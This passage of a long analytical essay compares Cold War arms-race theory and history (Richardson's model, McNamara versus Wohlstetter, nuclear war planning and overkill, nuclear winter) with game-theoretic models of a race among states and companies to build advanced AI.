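| 30 | 95 | 1,909 |

The grievances are the same in both columns, and only the nervousness differs. This led Richardson to suspect that much of what people blame on a rival's aggressive intentions (g) is really defensiveness (k). When the reactions are strong enough, even two contented countries can race if they start with too many weapons. The equations also imply that disarmament won't last while grievances remain, because a country with g above zero will start to rearm even from zero weapons.

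Richardson tried the model on the years before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumed that both sides had the same reaction rate k and fatigue rate a. This let him add the two equations and work with total spending, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, plotting each year's increase against the total gave four points very close to a straight line. The slope, which equals k − a, was about 0.73 a year, well inside the unstable range.

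The fit rests on only four points, and adding the two sides' spending together removed the information about who was reacting to whom. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) explains that the good fit proves less than it seems to, because spending could grow exponentially for other reasons. It would also do so if each country ignored the other completely and had a military industry pushing up its own budget, or if both were responding to a third country.

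Later researchers tested directly whether one country's arms help to predict changes in the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan were among the better examples of one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Results also vary with the measure of arms and the form of the equation, so a researcher can try different versions until one agrees with what he already believed. Richardson called his equations "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think" and didn't claim to have found a law.

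### The model against the stockpiles

The American nuclear stockpile grew about 62-fold between 1950 and 1960, while the Soviet stockpile was still small. From 1965 to 1970, the American stockpile fell by about 5,000 warheads while the Soviet one nearly doubled. If k was positive, meaning that Soviet weapons drove American growth, and nothing else had changed, the American stockpile should have grown fastest when the Soviet threat was largest, but roughly the reverse happened.

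Fatigue could explain part of this, because by 1965 the United States had a far larger arsenal to maintain. A rough calculation from the five-year averages for 1955–60 and 1965–70 fits both periods even with k set to zero. The American stockpile would then have climbed towards about 24,000 warheads whatever the Soviet Union did, close to the actual number in 1980. But the same calculation predicts almost no change in the stockpile between 1960 and 1965, when the United States added 12,500 warheads, so a purely domestic explanation fails as well.

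The Soviet buildup looks more like a reaction, at least until the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States, and it built faster in the late 1960s than in the early 1960s. But it kept building after it had caught up. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built up when the United States did and also when it slowed down.

Missiles take years to design and deploy, so neither side could respond at once, and planners based their decisions on the force they expected their rival to have by the time new missiles were ready. A delayed reaction to a forecast is hard to detect in annual warhead counts. It also makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders can fit it to almost any record if they are free to choose the delay and guess what each side expected.

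### McNamara and Wohlstetter

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known account of the nuclear race as a chain of reactions. In a speech to news editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, he said that a build-up of nuclear forces on either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, "necessarily" triggered reactions on the other, whatever the two governments intended. His example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), which shoots down incoming warheads. He argued that if the United States put a heavy ABM system around its cities, the Soviets would build enough extra offensive missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin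 as bemused.

McNamara's speech contained a second explanation, which people often confuse with this one. He described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry: when a weapon works, pressure comes from many directions to buy too many. That pressure is domestic and can arise without a rival. The speech was itself an example, because in it McNamara announced a light ABM system, ostensibly against China, even though his own argument had undermined the case for it.

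McNamara had also once contributed to the excess. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) prints part of a December 1962 conversation in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed, then buy twice that number. In 1967, he still said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case".

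Albert Wohlstetter attacked this whole account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He argued that the reaction would spiral only if the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces. To see whether it had, he compared 51 forecasts that defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 cases, and even the top of the range reached the true figure in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the actual increase averaged three times the middle forecast.

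In *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) looked for an arms spiral in American forces and could not find one. He calculated that the American budget for strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the strategic stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. The United States had added new missiles but retired almost 1,500 medium bombers, and he thought critics of the Pentagon had noticed only the additions.

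Wohlstetter also denied that a larger threat must produce a larger response. McNamara had decided against a heavy missile defence because Soviet forces were growing so much that the defence would have been futile. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because its planners underestimated how soon they would face hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. A state weighs the possible gain from a response against its other goals. Wohlstetter wrote that the theory is a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" covers doing more, doing less and doing nothing.

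Wohlstetter's evidence is strong against the claim that American arms grew exponentially. It is less informative about the years when they did grow, because his forecasts begin in 1962, just after the missile gap, and his budget series begins when the build-up was already near its height. Totals also miss reactions in the kind of weapon each side bought. Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered him in 1975 with an essay called "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), recounts the essay's argument in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. It pointed to Soviet work on missile defence in the mid-1960s. The United States had responded with its own missile-defence programme and with missiles carrying several warheads, which could overwhelm a defence. Moscow then began to do the same. This is the clearest chain of action and reaction in the nuclear record,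 and it took place while the American strategic budget was falling.

Warnke wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programmes and see whether the Soviet Union would hold back too. Wohlstetter's readers mostly concluded instead that the United States had already been holding back and that the Soviet Union had taken advantage of it. The Soviet modernisation of the 1970s alarmed Americans, and Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, lists the resulting sense of vulnerability among the causes of the confrontation at the end of the decade. The argument continues. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which favours modernising the American arsenal, complains that opponents of modernisation have been repeating the action-reaction story since the early 1960s and that few people know enough of the history to challenge it.

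### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson thought that an unstable race could end in war, although his equations do not represent a decision to fight. The historians he read gave his view little support. They mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published figures that seemed to settle whether arms races lead to war. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race between the two sides, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

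Paul Diehl retested the link between arms races and war in 1983 and found almost none. Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could appear in his table many times, with an arms race before most of the entries. Diehl combined such cases and used a simpler measure of an arms race, rapid increases in military spending by both sides in the three years before the dispute. This left 86 disputes. Of the 12 that followed a build-up by both sides, 3 (25 percent) led to war, compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). The gap was smaller than Wallace's, and most of the wars had started without a mutual build-up.

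Most scholars now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether arms races cause wars or countries arm because they already expect a war. Some later findings suggest that nuclear weapons reduce the danger. The American-Soviet race ended without a war between the two countries, but this is only one case.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Richardson's model does not explain what determines the value of k. In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why some rivals react much more sharply than others, and singled out two conditions.

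How strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, which Richardson's model represents as k and l, depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, both can be safe at once with a modest response, so k and l stay small. If it is more than a dollar, each must outspend the other to be safe, and in a crisis both are tempted to strike first. What leaders believe about this balance matters as much as the truth. In 1914 they thought attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

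The other condition is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade anyone. If a state can protect itself by building fortresses, its neighbours can see that it means no harm, and they have reason to worry if it builds something else. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
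|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | The most dangerous case: states must arm heavily, and arming looks like aggression | Peaceful states can signal their intentions, but an aggressor may still profit |
| **Defence is easier** | States alarm each other, but can usually find a level of arms that leaves both safe | The safest case |

No state could block a large nuclear missile attack, so each state's safety depended on being able to retaliate. This reversed the usual sense of which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. Submarine-launched missiles could destroy cities but were too inaccurate to hit silos, so they didn't threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate and counted as defensive. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) that protected cities counted as offensive because they did threaten that ability, which is why McNamara thought they would set off a Soviet build-up.

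AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is training. It is much less certain whether AI favours attack. If the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm everyone else, the race would belong in the most dangerous box. If AI helps defenders about as much as attackers, both sides could still feel safe with roughly equal systems.

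### Three games

Game theory analyzes the same problem in terms of what each side would prefer to do, given what the other does. In the tables below, each side either holds back or builds. Each side ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the row player's ranking is listed first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
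| **Build** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't solve this in a single round, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it trusts the other to keep theirs. If the game repeats, restraint can last as long as each side expects the other to punish cheating.

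**Stag hunt**

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Build** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, both sides like mutual restraint best, so neither wants to build weapons if the other holds back. But a side that expects its rival to build will build too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and fear may keep both sides in the worse one, where both build.

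**Chicken**

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Build** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the worst result is for both to press on. Each wants the other to swerve, and each would swerve if certain that the other would not. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can commit first or seem more reckless. An inspector who proves that both sides are keeping an agreement solves the stag hunt, but in chicken each side learns from the same proof that it could safely press on.

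### Which game fits the race to AGI

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute that did much of the early game theory of nuclear war, have modelled the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two identical countries, with the same information and the same view of the risks, simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one reaches AGI and receives a larger payoff, while the other receives a smaller one from adopting the technology later. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. They may still accelerate when the risk is greater, but cooperation becomes more stable.

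This example uses invented numbers to show how the size of the risk changes the game. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 10 and the second gains 4. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has an 80 percent chance. If the winner accelerated, both countries suffer an expected harm r, because a dangerous system would not stay inside one country's borders. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

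| Harm r | Both hold back | It alone accelerates | Rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 7 | 0.8 | −2.8 | −3 | Holding back is always better |

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until r reaches 2.25, then a stag hunt until r reaches 9. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to start the race, but each would join if its rival did, because most of the danger would already exist and holding back would mainly give up the prize. The game becomes chicken if disaster is likely only when both accelerate.

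Much of the published disagreement is about the size of r. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes it a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* says that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that view because it holds that they underestimate the risks of speed and overestimate the benefits of winning. Roussel argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

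A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), combines both views. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding breakthrough weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Repetition usually helps cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so this result is a reason not to assume that the rivalry will ease with time. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

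None of these models can show which game governments are playing, because modellers choose the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, assigns capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In practice, the outcome depends on how large each government believes r to be, and the two may disagree. In the example above, suppose American leaders put r at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 5. The Americans accelerate whatever China does. The Chinese would have preferred mutual restraint, but they see the Americans accelerating and do the same. One confident government is enough to start the race, which is a good reason to doubt that the stag hunt is as hopeful as it looks. Abraham and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their own model: the incentives will favour speed until countries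 share an understanding of the risks and build ways to coordinate around it.

### What to measure, and who responds to whom

Testing Richardson's model on AI requires deciding what x measures. Total computing power, the closest equivalent to a missile count, is probably the best candidate. Spending is easier to find in company accounts, but it measures input rather than output. Test scores are closer to what rivals fear, but they have no natural unit, so doubling a score doesn't mean doubling any real-world quantity.

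The fatigue term is harder to apply to AI. Warheads earn nothing, so the burden grows with the arsenal. A company can sell access to its models, and if the revenue covers the cost, the fatigue coefficient a, the main restraint in the equations, shrinks towards zero. Chinese laboratories are also held back by American limits on chip exports, which Richardson's model has no term for. Smith notes another difficulty, which the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator raised about new military technologies in 1999. Richardson's equations assume that each extra unit of effort brings the same result as the last or less. If it brings more, the leader's advantage grows, and rivals may give up the contest and look for a different weapon. AI could work that way if better models help build the next ones faster.

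It is also unclear who A and B are. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but they assume in their model that countries guide the choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, describes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. The government players tended to focus on China, and the laboratory players on developing AI quickly. This is weak evidence because the participants were acting out what they already believed about the world, but events since 2022 fit the same pattern.

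Government measures respond openly to China, and the US chip controls of October 2022 name it. The companies' big decisions respond more to each other than to China. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red" and was hurrying out a chatbot, which it announced in February 2023. Two large American spending plans were announced too early to be responses to DeepSeek's R1, which is rough evidence that China wasn't driving them. Microsoft announced about $80 billion of data-centre spending for its 2025 financial year on 3 January 2025, more than two weeks before R1 appeared, and OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate project the day after R1 appeared. Soon afterwards Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI.

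Smith's identification problem applies here too. Companies that buy the same new chips, read the same research and talk to the same investors will raise their spending together even if none of them is watching the others. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better evidence than the spending totals that companies respond to each other, because its timing and cause are known.

If the companies are reacting to each other, adding another can destabilize the race. Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable alone. Suppose each of three companies has a fatigue of 0.5 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.3. Any two of them would reach a stable level of spending, since 0.3 is less than 0.5. With all three in the market, each reacts to its rivals with a combined strength of 0.6, and their spending grows without limit even though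 none has become more aggressive or more afraid. A treaty between the United States and China would not stop that race unless it also bound the companies. An American law that slowed every American laboratory equally could ease it without China's consent, provided the companies react more to each other than to DeepSeek.

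## Why the arsenals outgrew any use, and whether AI has a point of enough

Rivals may keep adding weapons in reaction to each other for a long time, but that doesn't explain why either would want tens of thousands. By 1961 the American war plan covered almost every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more, 295 cities in all, according to *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. The stockpile then held more than 20,000 warheads and grew for another six years. Overkill is destructive capacity beyond what a state needs to destroy every target that matters. Individual bombs became larger first, and then the number of bombs increased.

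### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, asked its scientific advisers whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair. They wanted more bomb material, small bombs for the battlefield, and fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel. But none of them would endorse a crash programme for the Super, even though they thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years.

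Their objection began with physics. Once a fission bomb had lit the fusion fuel, a designer could make the explosion as large as he liked by adding deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen. The committee expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. A blast spreads in three dimensions but a city is flat, so the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the energy, and 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs, and it saw no economic case for a small one. The remaining use was to devastate hundreds of square miles at once, which meant killing vast numbers of civilians. The committee's majority argued that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its stock of atomic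 bombs as with a Super of its own.

Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought existing methods would probably detect any test that broke the pledge. This was reasonable, because American planes had just picked up dust from the Soviet atomic bomb.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the Soviet Union would pursue the hydrogen bomb whatever Washington did, and that a country without it would look weak. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the Chiefs thought the scientists had strayed into strategy. The physicist Edward Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, the United States could only delay it by some years. The main disagreement was over what a Soviet hydrogen bomb would change.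 The committee thought it would add little to the harm each side could already do. The Chiefs thought that having the smaller bomb would put the United States at a disadvantage in every confrontation, even if no one fought.

President Truman asked three officials whether to build the hydrogen bomb. One was against it, one was for it and one was undecided. The defence secretary, who was for it, sent Truman the Joint Chiefs' recommendation without going through the other two. Truman had made up his mind by the time he met all three on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. He announced only that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Foster, the acting defence secretary,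 recalled in a later memorandum (*Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*) that Truman had left the scale of the effort to the Commission and the Defense Department, the two bodies that would make and use the bombs.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. His account weakens the case for the mutual pledge Fermi and Rabi hoped for, but not York's claim, because the United States could have been safe without the Super even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead.

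The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, several hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest weapon the Americans deployed yielded about 25 megatons, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one of 50. After that, most new warheads were smaller. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance helps as much as multiplying its yield by eight, so designers concentrated on improving guidance. The power of a single bomb therefore did have a point of enough, which both sides reached in about a decade.

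### How war plans created demand

War planners began with a list of targets. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, describes a 1948 plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, when the United States owned about 50 bombs. By 1956 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, had listed more than 1,200 cities between East Germany and China. UNIAN's *US declassifies list of Cold War nuclear targets in USSR* reports that it had picked 179 aim points in Moscow alone. In 1985 the list of potential nuclear targets had about 16,000 entries.

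Better intelligence made the target lists longer. The satellites that disproved the missile gap also showed where Soviet airfields, depots and headquarters were. Each was a potential target, so the demand for warheads could rise even as the estimated threat fell.

Planners then had to decide how many weapons each target needed. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of arriving and destroying its target, and that one weapon's failure has no bearing on another's. If planners aim n weapons at the same point, the chance that at least one succeeds is

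P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.7, one weapon gives 70 percent, two give 91 and three give 97. The third weapon costs as much as the first but adds only six percentage points. Turning the formula round gives the number of weapons needed for a chosen level of certainty,

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

Raising P from 90 to 99 percent doubles n, whatever the value of p. When Robert McNamara visited the planning staff in February 1961, York, by then the Pentagon's head of research, told him that a standard of 99 percent would double the force the country needed and one of 70 percent would halve it. This seemingly technical choice could therefore change the number of warheads by thousands.

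*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified papers to show the planners' standards. SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, was the first American plan to combine the nuclear forces of all the services. Its guidance asked for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces. The planners raised this to 97 percent for 202 of the aim points, which takes three weapons per point if each has a 70 percent chance of success. They counted only blast damage, ignoring fire and radiation, and assumed that a bomb that missed did no damage. By their rules, a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb (equal to 22,000 tons of TNT) destroyed in 1945, needed three 80-kiloton bombs.

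The plan had a smaller version, for the bombers and missiles that were kept ready at all times, and a larger one for the full force. These totals are from Burr, and the figures for explosive power and deaths are from the historian Fred Kaplan.

| SIOP-62 | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Explosive power (megatons) | 2,164 | 7,847 |
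| Expected deaths, Soviet Union and China | 175 million | 285 million |

Other estimates vary, probably because they cover different countries and effects. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs expected the full attack to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Poles. McKinzie and colleagues give a range of 360 to 525 million deaths for the whole plan. All the official figures were probably too low, since the planners left out the fires. The plan treated the communist countries as a single enemy, whichever of them had gone to war. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it would kill millions of Chinese even if China had stayed out of the war.

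The same Joint Chiefs' report estimated that a US first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The arsenal was much larger than it needed to be to destroy Soviet society, but it was too small, or its planners too poorly informed, to protect Americans from retaliation. Phil Walton, a retired missile officer, replied to the Unredacted post that there had never been any such thing as overkill. He pointed out that fewer than half of the bombers and early missiles were on alert at any time, so planners had to aim several different weapons at each important target. He is right that p was low in 1961, but that doesn't explain why the planners left fire out of their damage estimates or why they wanted 97 percent.

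The armed services argued over the plan from the start. The Army and Navy thought its damage standards excessive, and Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, warned that the fallout could be a hazard to the United States and its friends. The Air Force wanted no extra limits. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs, held that any error of judgement should be on the safe side. These positions suited each service's weapons. The Navy's new Polaris submarine missiles were too inaccurate for hardened targets, so the Navy gained from a strategy of threatening cities, while a long list of military targets favoured the Air Force.

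President Eisenhower privately agreed with the critics but sided with the Air Force in practice. In 1958 he said that there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most economically. Two years later, after his science adviser briefed him on the plan, he said that it frightened the devil out of him. By then he had already decided to have a single plan, and it took effect under his successor. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, saw that the planners had wrongly started from the weapons available and found targets for all of them, rather than starting from an objective. Their damage standards then gave the services a reason to ask for more weapons, and planners had to find targets for those in the next plan.

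Cost seldom limited the buildup. The expensive part of making warheads was building the plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium, and the United States built these on an enormous scale in the early 1950s. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices. Only about 7 percent of that went on the warheads themselves, or roughly $6 million each, while more than half went on bombers, missiles and submarines.

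Putting several warheads on one missile weakened even that restraint, since adding a warhead no longer required another missile. From 1970 the United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of nearly 500 submarine missiles. The number of long-range missiles stayed at about 1,700, while the number of warheads on them rose to around 7,000.

### McNamara's measure of enough

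Once in office, McNamara needed an argument for refusing the services' requests. He chose assured destruction, the ability to do intolerable damage to the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. In November 1962 he proposed to President Kennedy that the ability to kill 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of its industry would be enough. Any further weapons would have to be justified by how much they limited damage to the United States.

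His staff had calculated how the damage grew with the size of the attack. The first three columns below come from McKinzie and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them by subtraction and division.

| Megatons delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed (%) | Deaths per extra megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 65 | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 74 | 110,000 |
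| 800 | 94 | 77 | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 79 | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80 | 23,000 |

The curve flattens because the first warheads hit the largest cities. Beyond about 850 one-megaton warheads, McNamara explained, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 megatons would destroy only another three percent of Soviet industry. Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gave later versions of these figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. They put the damage from 100 megatons at 15 percent of the population and 59 percent of industry, and the damage from 200 megatons at 21 and 72 percent. They too found sharply diminishing returns at higher levels.

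The curve shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but not how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a judgement that McNamara had reached and others had accepted. The threshold lies near the bend in the curve, which suggests that officials chose it partly because going further was poor value. Critics from opposite camps agree that the formula can't establish what would deter. Payne (2012), who thinks deterrence may need more than the formula allows, objects to its "apparent mathematical precision". McKinzie and colleagues, who want an arsenal in the hundreds, complain that nobody knew what the other side found intolerable.

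Even a firm limit of 400 megatons delivered allows a much larger arsenal. If a surprise attack destroys half the force and 80 percent of the surviving weapons work, a country needs 1,000 one-megaton warheads to deliver 400. If it wants bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver that much alone, it needs 3,000. That is still less than a tenth of the American stockpile in 1967. The rest consisted largely of battlefield, naval and air-defence weapons, along with bombs and missiles for military targets that McNamara's calculation left out.

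The criterion helped McNamara in budget disputes but did not change the war plan. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) shows that a staff review of June 1964 still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society by attacking its nuclear forces, conventional forces and cities together.

Leitenberg, in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, explains why a limit was hard to apply. For assured destruction, planners can calculate how many warheads are enough, because the targets are cities and factories, which don't move and whose number hardly changes. Both superpowers had more warheads than that long before their arsenals peaked. A force meant to destroy the enemy's own weapons needs to grow with every missile the enemy adds, because each one is another target. There is a point of enough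 for such a force only if the enemy stops building.

### "Destroy the planet many times over"

The popular claim that nuclear arsenals could destroy the world many times over is false if taken literally. *Nuclear Weapon Destructiveness*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, calculates that a typical modern warhead can wreck about 34 square miles and that some 4,000 of them, perfectly spread out, would cover an area the size of Montana. On the same generous assumption, all 70,000 warheads of 1986 would cover about four percent of the world's land.

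The claim is close to true of cities. The world had about 4,200 cities of more than 100,000 people in 2010, and the arsenals of 1986 held about 16 warheads for each. McKinzie and colleagues calculated that in 1999 the fires from 51 large warheads would have reached a quarter of Russia's population. Reaching the same share would have taken 124 warheads in the United States and 368 in China. One American submarine could carry 192 such warheads.

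Deaths far from the explosions depend mainly on smoke. In 1983 a group of scientists that included Carl Sagan proposed that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for weeks or months, an effect they called nuclear winter. In later models, from about 2007 onwards, it stays aloft for years. Lili Xia and co-authors (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled how different amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries, assuming that international trade in food stops. In their smallest war, India and Pakistan use 100 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some 27 million people die in the attacks, and by the end of the second year there is no food for a further 255 million. In the largest, the United States and Russia use 4,400 warheads, and more than five billion people starve.

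The weak point in Xia's estimates is the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires in the smaller war and found that most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it. The nuclear-winter researchers replied that Reisner's group had modelled an American suburb with too little in it to burn. A team at the Livermore laboratory concluded in 2020 that the result depends largely on how much fuel a city holds. In 2025 the National Academies reviewed every stage, from weapons and fires to crops and economies, and found large uncertainties in each. Xia's death tolls are best read as estimates for a given amount of soot, not as forecasts for a given war.

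If the higher estimates are right, a country that fired a few hundred warheads at cities would cause famine at home even if nobody fired back. Its point of enough would then be far lower than McNamara's.

No crop model shows that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Even Xia's worst case leaves more than a billion people alive, some of them in countries such as Australia that could still feed themselves. Extinction would require every surviving group to die out over the following decades. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), guessed that nuclear war had about a one in 1,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity's future within a century. His guess for AI was one in ten. Comparisons of the two dangers therefore often set a nuclear catastrophe that physicists have modelled in some detail against a worse AI catastrophe that nobody can model yet.

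### Whether AI has a ceiling

AI does have a point of enough for a few uses. Once a program reads postcodes as accurately as a clerk, a better one is worth very little. The uses that drive the race are more open-ended. A laboratory that wants to discover drugs, write software or find flaws in an enemy's networks has no fixed list of targets to work through. Its equipment is also more flexible, since an extra chip can train a new model, run more copies of an old one or serve a paying customer, while an extra warhead sits in storage once every target is covered.

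Spending and computing power have grown accordingly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025, about 1,600 times as many as for GPT-3. By comparison, the American nuclear stockpile grew by about 50 percent a year between 1950 and 1960.

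Costs have risen more slowly than computation because chips keep improving, but they have still risen fast. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $32 billion on capital investment in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's capital investment rose from $28 billion to $72 billion over the same period. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, though data centres and chips account for most of the increase.

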